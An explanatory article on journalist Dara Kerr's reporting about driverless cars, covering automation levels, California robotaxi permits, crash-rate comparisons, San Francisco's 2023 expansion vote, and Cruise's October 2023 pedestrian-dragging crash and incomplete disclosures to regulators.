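# Dara Kerr's reporting on driverless cars and Tesla's automation claims

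## Dara Kerr's career and the basics of automated driving

Dara Kerr is an American technology reporter who has written about self-driving cars, ride-hailing companies and the people who work for them. She has reported for CNET, a technology news site; The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates the technology industry; NPR, the American public radio network; and the Guardian. Much of her work on driverless cars dates from 2023. In August of that year, California let robotaxi companies, which sell rides in automated cars, expand in San Francisco. In October, it ordered one of them, Cruise, to take its driverless cars off the road. Robotaxi companies have long promised safer streets, but whether they have kept that promise depends on what a given car can do without a human and how one counts its crashes.

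### From ride-hailing to robotaxis

Kerr began as a freelancer, writing about El Salvador's civil war and an Oakland shepherd whose goats help prevent wildfires, according to Chris Roush (2022) in *The Markup labor reporter Kerr departing for new opportunity*. She became a senior reporter at CNET. According to the biography on The Markup's *Dara Kerr* page, she covered the gig economy there, including sexual assault in ride-hailing, the companies' fights with regulators, and the thin protections for their workers. Her beat also included self-driving cars, Airbnb's regulatory battles, and lab-grown meat, according to NPR's hiring announcement, which Roush (2023) printed in *NPR hires Kerr to cover tech*.

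*Uber And Lyft Drivers Are Being Carjacked at Alarming Rates* (2021), Kerr's best-known project at The Markup, concerned human drivers. She had heard scattered accounts and wanted firmer evidence, so she built a database from news reports, police reports and interviews. She confirmed 124 carjackings and attempted carjackings of ride-hail drivers across the country. The database covered 18 months, and 11 of the drivers died, The Markup later reported. The headline uses the word "rates", but 124 is a count. Calculating a rate would also require the number of trips or hours that drivers worked, and a count made this way misses unreported attacks. Crash figures for automated cars have the same two problems.

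Kerr started at NPR on January 9, 2023. The *Dara Kerr* page at KUOW, Seattle's public radio station, and an earlier version of that page together list six pieces on driverless cars from the second half of that year. They appear alongside stories on Google's antitrust trial, Amazon's sellers and teenagers on Instagram, so driverless cars were one part of a general technology beat. Her later NPR work, listed on MPR News' *Dara Kerr* page, included stories on TikTok's internal documents and a state fight over minimum pay for Uber and Lyft drivers. She had left by November 18, 2024, when Roush (2024) published *Tech reporter Kerr departs NPR*. On December 12, Roush reported her new job in *Guardian hires Kerr as a tech reporter* (2024). This account draws on her 2023 NPR stories, without consulting her Guardian articles.

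### Who has to brake

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At Level 0 the human drives, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system does both, while a human watches the road and stays ready to take over. From here on, "driver assistance" means Level 2. At Level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions and the human may look away, but must take over when the system prompts them to. A Level 4 car needs no human to step in as long as it stays within set limits, such as a mapped part of one city. The driverless cars that carry passengers in American cities are Level 4. Level 5 would remove the limits, and no company had reached it as of late 2025.

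Suppose a car is moving at 30 miles an hour and the car ahead stops dead. Under driver assistance the software will probably brake. If it fails to, the person in the driver's seat must do it, and police and insurers will look first to that person if nobody does. In a driverless car the software has to brake because nobody else has the job. The passenger in the back has no more duty to watch the road than a passenger in an ordinary taxi, and responsibility moves toward the company that built or runs the car. (How far it moves depends on state law and on the facts of the crash.)

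A company that markets a system doing only part of the driving could be liable if the system malfunctions or if the driver misuses it, according to Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina quoted on Stanford CIS's page *CBS News tests out Tesla's autopilot technology*. After a crash, the driver and the company can disagree about the cause. Tech Brew's *The Tesla car crash blame game* describes a Model 3 that veered into a Texas house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver blamed the automated system. A Tesla executive answered that the driver had overridden it by flooring the accelerator, apparently based on the company's own reading of the crash data. At that point, nobody had confirmed which feature was on, if any.

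Driver assistance also requires the human to step in when the software fails, which is hard to do in time. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 44 feet every second. A driver who needs a second and a half to notice that the software is not braking and move a foot to the pedal travels 66 feet before slowing. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued in Scientific American's *Uber Self-Driving Car Fatality Reveals the Technology's Blind Spots* that the human has to take over before the car meets a situation it cannot handle, since most crashes happen too suddenly for the driver to intervene at the last minute.

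Attention alone may not be enough either. In February 2016, one of Google's test cars hit a bus at very low speed while edging around sandbags. The person on board had seen the bus but left the software in control because they believed the bus would yield, according to Physics Today's *A Google self-driving car may have been at fault in an accident* (2016). A human driver might have made the same wrong guess.

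### Regulators and permits

No single American agency approves self-driving cars. Broadly, the federal government regulates the vehicle, and the states regulate drivers, registration and the use of the roads. Automakers certify their own new models as meeting federal safety standards and do not need a federal inspector's approval before selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does most of its work on automation after vehicles are sold. It can look into a single crash, as it did in the Texas case, or open a defect investigation into a group of vehicles. A defect investigation formally begins with a preliminary evaluation, which may lead to a deeper engineering analysis and then to a recall. NHTSA can order a recall if the automaker will not start one.

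The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, determines their causes and makes recommendations, but it cannot order recalls. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the board sent a team and later sharply criticized the company.

Two California agencies also regulate driverless cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants and suspends permits to test and deploy them, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry paying passengers. A robotaxi company therefore has to satisfy both. By January 2019, for instance, the CPUC had admitted the startup Zoox to its pilot program for passenger service, according to The Drive's *Featured in self-driving cars* page. This division of authority is why it was the CPUC that allowed the San Francisco expansion in August 2023, but the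 DMV that suspended Cruise that October.

Driver assistance mostly falls outside these permits because California's law on autonomous vehicles covers only cars that can drive without a human actively controlling or monitoring them. Under that definition, a car whose maker tells buyers to keep watching the road is an ordinary car with extra features, and Tesla has sold Autopilot and Full Self-Driving on that basis.

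Uber tried to apply the same reasoning to a test fleet. On December 14, 2016, it began matching San Francisco riders with what it called "a Self-Driving Uber" in its launch statement. Within hours, the DMV warned that the service was illegal without a permit, as Pritchard (2016) reported in *California, Uber still negotiating self-driving car legality (Update)*. To get one, a company only had to pay $150, show proof of insurance and agree that a human driver could take control, according to Pritchard and Liedtke in *Uber self-driving cars hit the streets of San Francisco*. Uber replied that its cars were not fully self-driving because they had human drivers behind the wheel. The state then revoked the registrations of 16 cars, which ended the trial, according to ITPro's *Uber's self-driving trial hits red light in San Francisco*.

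Smith, who had followed the drafting of the California law in 2012, told Pritchard and Liedtke that a lawyer could defend Uber's literal reading of it. But the drafters had meant the test permit as a step companies would take before offering service to the public. Smith recalled discussing at the time that, because the law required a human to oversee testing, a company might one day call its cars supervised and skip the permit, as Uber later tried to do.

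Uber again benefited from having a person behind the wheel when video surfaced of one of its cars running a red light. The company blamed and suspended the person monitoring the car. Fortune (2017) later reported that the mapping software had missed at least six red lights. The software had a fault regardless of who was legally in charge, and suspending one employee would not have fixed it.

Some engineers thought the rules were too loose. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, told a House hearing in July 2023 that existing rules placed no "meaningful limits" on companies developing fully autonomous cars, and that the companies had strong incentives to cut corners (Koopman, 2023, *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*). He was describing regulation across the country. California's permits gave the state more leverage than his description suggests, at least over companies that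 accepted they needed a permit.

### Counting crashes

In September 2014, California also began requiring crash reports from companies with permits to test self-driving cars. The Associated Press reviewed the reports the following spring. Fortune (2015) reported that Google then acknowledged 11 crashes over 1.7 million miles of driving, nearly 1 million of them in self-driving mode. Chris Urmson, who ran the project, wrote that the self-driving car had not caused any of the crashes.

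Eleven crashes in 1.7 million miles is about 6.5 per million, but that mileage includes miles driven by humans as well as by the software. Dividing by the self-driving miles alone is right only if all 11 crashes happened in self-driving mode. Urmson's statement is about fault, which is separate from how often the cars crash. A car that brakes oddly may be hit from behind more often than other cars without being legally at fault.

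The crash total from a supervised test also leaves out crashes that the supervisor prevents. Google later said that human intervention had prevented 11 further crashes during testing on California roads, according to Stanford CIS's *Google says its futuristic self-driving cars needed some old-fashioned human intervention* page. Smith called the rate of potential collisions "not terribly high, but certainly not trivial", and said it was hard to compare with human drivers because people never report many of their minor bumps.

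An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of comparison matters. A robotaxi fleet drives 20 million miles, all on city streets, and reports 60 crashes, including every scraped bumper. Human drivers in the same region drive 100 million miles and have 200 police-reported crashes. They drive 60 million of those miles on freeways, with 40 crashes, and 40 million on city streets, with 160 crashes.

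| Comparison (all numbers invented) | Robotaxis, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Every recorded crash, all roads | 3.0 (60 in 20 million) | 2.0 (200 in 100 million) |
| Every recorded crash, city streets only | 3.0 (60 in 20 million) | 4.0 (160 in 40 million) |
| Police-reported crashes, city streets only | 1.2 (24 in 20 million) | 4.0 (160 in 40 million) |
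| Crashes with an injury, city streets only | 0.4 (8 in 20 million) | 0.5 (20 in 40 million) |

On the first line, the robotaxis look 50% worse than human drivers. They look 25% better if freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile, are excluded, and 70% better if only crashes serious enough for a police report are counted. The last line, injury crashes, matters most to anyone crossing the street, but it is the least certain. Human drivers would have ten injury crashes on average over 20 million miles, and the fleet had eight. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have eight or fewer about a third of the time by chance.

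The same distortion can make a product look safer than it is. If people use a driver-assistance package mainly on freeways, its crash rate will look low compared with the average for all roads, whether or not the software prevents crashes.

Deaths are rarer still, at roughly one for every 100 million vehicle miles in the United States, according to an analysis of the Tempe crash by Stanford CIS (2018). Automated cars had driven far fewer miles than that at the time, so Stanford CIS wrote that a single death "may not tell us much statistically, but neither is it reassuring". A record without deaths would also have been weak evidence of safety. If deaths occur at random, a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers has a 37% chance of driving 100 million miles without one. That chance falls to 5% at about 300 million miles.

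The comparison also depends on which human drivers are included. The average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and old cars with worn brakes. A company that beats this average may still do worse than a sober adult in a new car, which is the more useful comparison for a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a professional taxi driver. The human and robotaxi data should also match in weather and time of day. Robotaxis drive empty part of the time, which reduces injuries because there are no occupants to hurt, but this is little evidence of how well the software drives.

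## August 2023: San Francisco's robotaxi expansion and the objections to it

In August 2023, Cruise, then owned by General Motors, and Waymo, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, defended their driverless cars with mileage totals and crash figures. San Francisco's fire department complained that the cars kept getting in its way. Crash rates don't include a car that blocks a firehouse driveway without crashing or hurting a passenger. Kerr's NPR stories from the week of the state's vote cover both arguments, with most of the detail on the emergency crews.

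### The fire near Golden Gate Park

In *San Francisco's police, fire departments fret about push for more self-driving cars*, published on August 11, Kerr described a large fire near Golden Gate Park that February. Dozens of fire trucks had responded, and police were cordoning off the area when a Waymo with nobody inside drove up. In police body-camera footage that the local news site Mission Local had obtained, one officer reported that the car was "inching slowly and closely" toward a main water line that firefighters had just filled. Another shouted at the car to go back and talked of lighting a flare to keep it off the line. The police managed to put the car in park, then waited for Waymo to collect it.

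The car took up police officers' time at a major fire, but Kerr did not report that it reached the line or hurt anyone. An officer can wave an ordinary driver away, but Kerr told NPR listeners on August 12, in *Driverless cars can now operate like taxis in San Francisco*, that these cars have no driver to talk to. Some had driven through yellow emergency tape, run over fire hoses or blocked one-way streets, and fire trucks had to back up and find another route. Police had smashed windows to disable some of the cars.

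Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) on August 7 that it was "not our job to babysit their vehicles". Kerr reported that the department had tracked 55 such incidents in six months, including five in the week before Nicholson spoke. Mission Local (2023) gave the same total but said it covered a year and a half, which would lower the rate from about two incidents a week to fewer than one.

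The city's wider log listed about 600 incidents since June 2022, mostly unexpected stops and other traffic disruptions. SFMTA's *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Authorization for Waymo* (2023), a filing from the city's transportation agency and two other local bodies, shows that reports about driverless Waymos rose from 5 in January to 34 in March and 30 in April, while reports about Cruise rose from 19 to 59 and 57 in the same months. Waymo was expanding its driverless service over that period, so some of the increase probably came from extra driving. The reports came from the public, city workers and social media, and people may also report more once a problem is in the news.

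Calculating a rate would have required the companies' mileage. The city admitted in its January protest that it could not tell whether Waymo drew fewer complaints than Cruise because it drove less or because it drove better. It also objected that the companies had submitted operating data under claims of confidentiality, leaving the public with redacted versions. Jeffrey Tumlin, the transportation agency's director, told KQED that the companies had "mostly denied all of our data requests around performance". The commission could fairly call the city's evidence incomplete, but the companies held much of the missing data.

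Nicholson argued that a blocked truck endangers the people in the building and the crew because a fire can double in size in a minute. Kerr's stories describe no case in which a delay made a fire or an injury worse. This limits what the 55 incidents can prove, but it does not make the concern unreasonable, especially as Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, was saying that the city could take several thousand more driverless cars. Kerr's written NPR story, which also ran as Connecticut Public's *California allows robo-taxis to expand and emergency responders aren't happy* (2023), reported that Cruise had 100 cars out by day and 300 at night, and that Waymo had about 100 out at any one time.

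### What the companies offered as evidence

At the August 7 meeting, Prashanthi Rao Raman of Cruise said the company's cars had driven more than 3 million miles "safely" and were safer for passengers than human drivers. The mileage total came without a crash count or a comparable figure for human drivers.

In July, Vogt had given investors a proper comparison. He said that over Cruise's first million miles, its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in similar environments, and 92% fewer in which they were the primary contributor. Vogt concluded that inattentive human drivers cause the vast majority of collisions. His percentages support part of this, because they imply that Cruise was mainly responsible for at most about 17% of its own collisions. For every 100 collisions among the human drivers, Cruise would have had 46, and even if the human drivers were mainly responsible for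 all 100 of theirs, Cruise would have been mainly responsible for only 8. The figures cannot show that the other drivers were inattentive, and the result depends on how Cruise assigned responsibility. A million miles is also too few to say much about deaths or serious injuries. Cruise did the analysis itself, and Tumlin's complaint about data applies to it.

Both companies also said that none of the incidents the police and fire departments cited had injured a passenger. Nicholson did not dispute this but argued that passengers were not the only people at risk. The Waymo at the February fire was carrying no passenger. Neither company directly explained to Kerr why its cars behaved this way around emergency vehicles. Waymo's spokesperson said the company was committed to working with first responders, and Cruise's said autonomous vehicles had a strong safety record.

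Beyond the company statistics, supporters of expansion told the commission that software does not drink, text or fall asleep, and women and LGBTQ riders said they would face less harassment in a car without a driver. CPUC's *Resolution Approving Waymo LLC's Application* (2023) lists 38 letters in support, from groups including the American Council of the Blind, United Spinal Association and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. A cab that comes at any hour is a large benefit to a blind person, even if it is no safer than one driven by a human.

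Kerr reported that more speakers opposed the expansion than supported it. Cyclists and pedestrians described near misses, and others objected to the cameras or to serving as test subjects. Neither side's turnout is a good measure of public opinion. Waymo brought dozens of employees in matching yellow shirts, and two of the union locals that spoke in favor had signed labor agreements with Cruise. Many other unions, including the Teamsters, opposed the plan because they expected it to put drivers out of work.

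### The vote

The commission voted 3 to 1 on August 10 to approve both companies' applications, after more than six hours of public comment. Kerr described the earlier passenger programs as "pretty limited", which was true mainly of paid rides. According to the commission's press release (CPUC, 2023), both companies could already give free driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise could also charge for driverless rides in parts of the city from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. The vote set no limit on fleet size, and it let both companies charge for driverless rides at any hour, which gave them a commercial reason to put many more cars on the street.

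Commission staff applied a narrow legal test, checking whether Waymo's application was complete and its Passenger Safety Plan reasonable. They ruled that the city's objections were not grounds for a formal protest, because a protest cannot reopen an earlier commission decision or rest purely on policy. The review focused on passengers, so it was poorly suited to problems such as a robotaxi blocking a fire engine. The city replied that state law also made the commission responsible for the safety of the general public. It proposed limiting hours, area and fleet size rather than refusing the application outright, and the commission could loosen those limits as the cars improved.

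Waymo argued that cities could deal with bad driving through ordinary traffic enforcement. The city answered that California law gave police no way to cite an automated vehicle for a moving violation, so Waymo faced no apparent consequence for an offense that would make a teenager lose their license. New state DMV rules have since allowed police to cite driverless cars, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

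SF-Marin Food Bank's *Driverless cars to fill the streets of San Francisco* quotes commission president Alice Reynolds, who voted yes, as saying the decision had to rest on "data and evidence, and on the proper scope of our authority". Commissioner John Reynolds accused opponents of relying on anecdotes, but he also said in the press release that "we do not yet have the data" to judge the cars against human drivers. If so, the companies' claim to be safer was also unproven, and he voted yes because of the technology's potential. He had been a lawyer for Cruise from 2019 to 2021, but someone who helped write the state's ethics law told Mission Local that he could legally vote because a one-year bar had expired.

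Genevieve Shiroma cast the only vote against the expansion. She wanted to wait until November 1 for Waymo and Cruise to explain how they would keep their cars out of emergency scenes. The commissioners instead agreed to check on progress in three months. San Francisco asked for a stay of both approvals, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). The DMV suspended Cruise after a crash in October, before the three months were up.

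### Waymo's crash record since the vote

Waymo now has far more data than either company had in 2023. Through June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's finding that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

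Waymo also said it had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. If 841 is 82% of the human total, human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo had about 185, or roughly 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles. These counts are too large for chance to explain the gap, so any serious error would have to be in the human benchmark.

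Waymo's researchers described how they built such a benchmark in an earlier comparison, which covered 56.7 million miles and appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They used police-reported crashes and estimated mileage from the areas where Waymo operates, then raised the human injury count to account for unreported crashes. That adjustment is reasonable, but if it is too large, it would make Waymo look safer than it is. Even if the 2026 benchmark overstated human injury crashes by half, Waymo would still have had 73% fewer.

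In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that auto insurers fund, published its own comparison over roughly 50 million miles. It also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, a 68% reduction, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. At those rates, Waymo had about 64 crashes over that distance, and human drivers would have had about 203.

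The reduction the institute found was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). San Francisco, which fought the expansion, therefore got about half the benefit that the overall figure suggests. Hughes (2026) was skeptical of the study in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, noting that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

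Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from earlier miles may not apply to the current cars. Still, the evidence on injuries is now strong, at least for city streets, and it supports what Waymo's backers hoped for in 2023.

None of these percentages measures how often a Waymo delays a fire engine. To address such delays, California regulations now let local emergency officials declare temporary zones that driverless cars must leave or avoid, and companies that ignore them risk losing permits, according to Sierra Daily News. The cars have two minutes to comply, and by Nicholson's estimate a fire could double in size twice in that time.

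### Construction zones and the freeway ban

San Francisco reported incidents to the commission in 2023, including one on January 13 in which a driverless Waymo drove into the middle of a construction site and stopped just short of an open trench where city employees were working. The city also warned that driverless cars had trouble following directions from human traffic officers. Both problems recurred on a larger scale in 2026.

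Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Curry's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 13 construction-zone incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026. Some drove past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in June and kept them off freeways, then began gradually restoring freeway service in late July.

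The incidents resumed. Waymo's recall filings list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The summer's changes did not solve the problem, and it is unclear whether they lowered the rate without the freeway mileage for each period. In one case, three Waymos entered the same construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. This fits well with the city's 2023 argument that one Waymo's mistake should count against the whole fleet, because the cars share a single automated driver and would repeat the error.

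Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that another Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Rivers reported that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". A department spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the closed-lane incidents had recurred despite restrictions and corrective actions after similar ones in May. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, though it kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The ban is consistent with the 82% figure, because a car can enter a work zone many times before it hits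 a worker, and a regulator has good reason to act before that happens. Freeway trips were also new, so Waymo's long record on city streets is weak evidence about them.

On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls, each covering what appears to be its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final fix for that problem by the end of the month, and its cars stayed off freeways. The other concerned intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software on November 6.

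Federal investigators are also asking whether an earlier fix failed. In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles after the company's robotaxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Waymo had updated its software in late 2025 to prevent this, but most violations came after the company said the fix was in place. NHTSA and the NTSB are separately investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

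## October to December 2023: Cruise's crash, suspension and decline

A week after the August 2023 permit vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck in San Francisco, injuring a passenger. The California DMV told the company to halve its fleet there to 150 cars. On October 2, another Cruise car ran over a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise three weeks later over the crash and the company's incomplete account of it.

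### The crash at Fifth and Market

The most detailed account comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) filed a partly redacted copy of Exponent's review with the CPUC, along with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. At about 9:29 p.m., a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. Both entered the intersection when the light turned green. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its hood and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

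The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. Its software had tracked her accurately until the first collision, then intermittently lost track of her as she tumbled. It sent commands to brake and steer right only a quarter of a second before impact. Cruise told the press that the car had "braked aggressively to minimize the impact", but it had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her.

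Exponent concluded that the car might have hit her even if the software had reacted to the Nissan collision, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but its own timings leave some doubt. The car covered nearly 80 feet in those 2.9 seconds, and firm braking from about 18 mph on a dry street takes roughly 15 feet. A driver who saw the Nissan hit her and took a second and a half to brake could have stopped with about 20 feet to spare. Exponent pointed out that a real driver might have been looking elsewhere or had a roof pillar in the way. Neither problem applied to the software, which was tracking both the woman and the Nissan. It did not predict that she might end up in the car's lane, which Exponent counted as a contributing factor.

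The car's next move was clearly a software failure. It stopped 1.8 seconds after hitting her, but less than a tenth of a second later it drove on with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph.

Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision based partly on which side of the car had been hit, which it calculated from the positions of nearby objects just before impact. The car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only the woman's raised leg, bent out toward the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the response to this side impact was to pull over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its digital map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop and the car moved off.

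The software's collision response treated anything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian, so recognizing the woman as a person would not have prevented this. The software misjudged where she was. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not track them. The car stopped because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise it could have kept driving for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over.

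An attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would have investigated before driving on, Exponent wrote. Koopman, the automated vehicle safety specialist, told Kerr much the same. (The Nissan's driver did worse, of course.)

By the afternoon of October 3, Cruise's safety and engineering teams were asking whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Such crashes were rare, as this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. But the fault was not limited to one car, and Cruise eventually recalled all 950 of its vehicles for an update that would have kept the car still on October 2. Until late October, Cruise kept running driverless cars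 without that update and launched rides in Houston.

### What Cruise told regulators and reporters

At 3:45 a.m. on October 3, a Cruise engineer posted on a company chat channel that the car appeared to have moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where staff discussed this. By 6:28 a.m., staff had a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the dragging. The employees who briefed officials that day planned to play the video and wait for questions.

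| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them on October 3 | When Cruise disclosed the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video that cut out before the dragging; no mention of it | Full video that afternoon; written account on November 3 |
| California DMV | A video whose content is disputed; no mention of the dragging | Full video on October 13 |
| City transportation, police and fire officials | The full video, several times | October 3, in answer to their questions |
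| CPUC | A phone call that did not mention the dragging | Full video on October 19 |
| Reporters | A video ending around the moment of impact | Public blog post on October 24 |

The evidence that Cruise was deceptive is strongest in its dealings with the press. Cruise had a fair complaint at first, because early news reports blamed its car and left out the Nissan. Overnight, its communications staff drafted a line for reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They apparently did not yet know this was misleading, but they kept using it well into the afternoon, hours after senior leaders had discussed the dragging and decided not to correct the company's public statement. The head of communications wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". When a *Forbes* reporter asked on October 5 whether the car had dragged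 the woman, Cruise chose not to answer.

Law professor Bryant Walker Smith called this the "undeniably egregious" part of the affair. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith (2024) argued that at some point Cruise began misleading the public intentionally. Internal messages support this, showing that the company's leaders considered a correction and rejected it.

Cruise's record with NHTSA is more mixed. Before the briefing, a Cruise lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The presenter's home internet connection failed during the video, and nobody told the officials what they had missed. Cruise sent them the full video at 1:40 p.m., which makes a plan to hide the dragging seem unlikely. Yet the written crash report it filed an hour later left the dragging out, even though NHTSA required a description of what happened after the crash. A paralegal who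 said he was unaware of the dragging drafted the report, and two lawyers who knew about the dragging were sent the draft for approval. A second report, ten days after the crash, said there were no updates. Cruise included the dragging in the third report only after GM urged it to.

Whether the DMV saw the dragging on October 3 remains disputed. The California DMV maintained in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the footage ended when the car first stopped. Several Cruise employees recalled playing the full video, but one agreed with the DMV, and a search of the presenter's computer did not resolve the question. When Cruise brought a different recording on October 13, a DMV official reportedly objected, "this is not the video we saw," and asked for the nine-camera view. That suggests Cruise had at least started the right video on October 3. But city officials who watched it without glitches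 asked about the second movement, so the DMV's staff probably missed the end. In any case, nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. According to secondhand accounts, one Cruise participant said afterward, "we dodged a bullet."

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit on October 24 on two grounds. It said the cars were not safe for public operation, because driving off with a pedestrian underneath had increased the risk of further injury. It also said Cruise had misrepresented safety information by failing to disclose that movement. The department suspended Cruise's driverless testing permit as well, but let the company keep testing with human safety drivers, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

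Vogt phoned the DMV's director that morning to plead for the permit and asked whether suspending it over a "human led accident" was good for the industry. He addressed neither ground for the suspension, because the DMV was not blaming Cruise for what the Nissan did.

### Kerr's reports on Cruise

Kerr's news story that day, published by Texas Public Radio as *California orders Cruise driverless cars off the roads because of safety concerns* (2023), covered the first ground well. She reported that a human driver had hit the woman first and that the Cruise car had then rolled over her and pulled her forward. She did not mention the misrepresentation charge, though it was in the DMV's public statement. She included Cruise's assurance that it had given regulators a video, but not the DMV's complaint that the important part was missing. Cruise spokesperson Navideh Forghani told her that engineers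 were looking for "potential enhancements" to the car's response to an "extremely rare event".

Kerr gave the disclosure dispute much more space in two pieces at the end of December. *The year is ending on a very different note for driverless cars*, a radio report broadcast on December 30, opened with an old recording of Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, on her first driverless ride. Barra said that after five minutes in the car, "the trust is there". Kerr repeated the phrase in the past tense, "The trust was there", and cited the permits California had granted Cruise and Waymo. She then covered the protests, the crash and the missing footage, and ended with Barra, who was now cutting hundreds of millions of dollars from Cruise's funding.

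The contrast is effective and fair to Barra, who had offered five minutes in a car as a reason the public would accept it. But her remark was about how passengers feel, and a passenger's comfort doesn't show how the car responds to someone lying in the road. When Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide in late October, it said it wanted to "rebuild public trust" (Fortune, 2023). Smith objected, for a related reason, that this assumed the company had earned trust in the first place, and he distinguished being trusted from being trustworthy.

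The broadcast described an autonomous vehicle hitting a woman and dragging her, but left out the Nissan whose human driver had struck her first and fled. Smith complained about this shorthand a few weeks later, calling it as incomplete as Cruise's own first statement. Kerr's written piece, which ran as WRVO's *Driverless car startup Cruise's no good, terrible year* (2023), did include the hit-and-run driver.

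The two pieces also differ on how long Cruise took to hand over the full video. Kerr wrote that the DMV put it at 10 days, which matches the dates in the suspension order. On air she said regulators put it at two weeks, which is closer to the 15 days for which the CPUC accused Cruise of withholding information.

Kerr's written piece traced the trouble to Cruise's hurry to grow. In July, Vogt had promised investors a fleet several times larger within six months. He was also aiming for annual revenue of $1 billion by 2025 and $50 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *How self-driving cars can gain the public's trust* (2023). Missy Cummings, who runs a robotics center at George Mason University, told Kerr that Cruise had been a "bull in a china shop" and that "everyone knew" it would have the worst accident. She was speaking in hindsight, and nothing in Exponent's review traces the side-impact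 error to fast growth. Her description better fits the decision to keep the fleet running on October 3.

Kerr also noted that Cruise and Waymo had published studies showing large reductions in crashes (74% in Cruise's case) but had not released the raw data. Koopman told her that the whole industry had used the same safety arguments as Cruise, so discrediting one company discredited them all. That was a reasonable prediction about public opinion, but Cruise's conduct was not evidence about the safety of Waymo's cars, whose later crash record is much stronger.

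Forghani told Kerr that Cruise would keep developing a commercial driverless service "with safety as our north star". GM said it remained committed to Cruise "as they refocus on trust, accountability and transparency". By then Vogt had resigned, and Cruise was laying off nearly a quarter of its staff.

### The penalties and GM's exit

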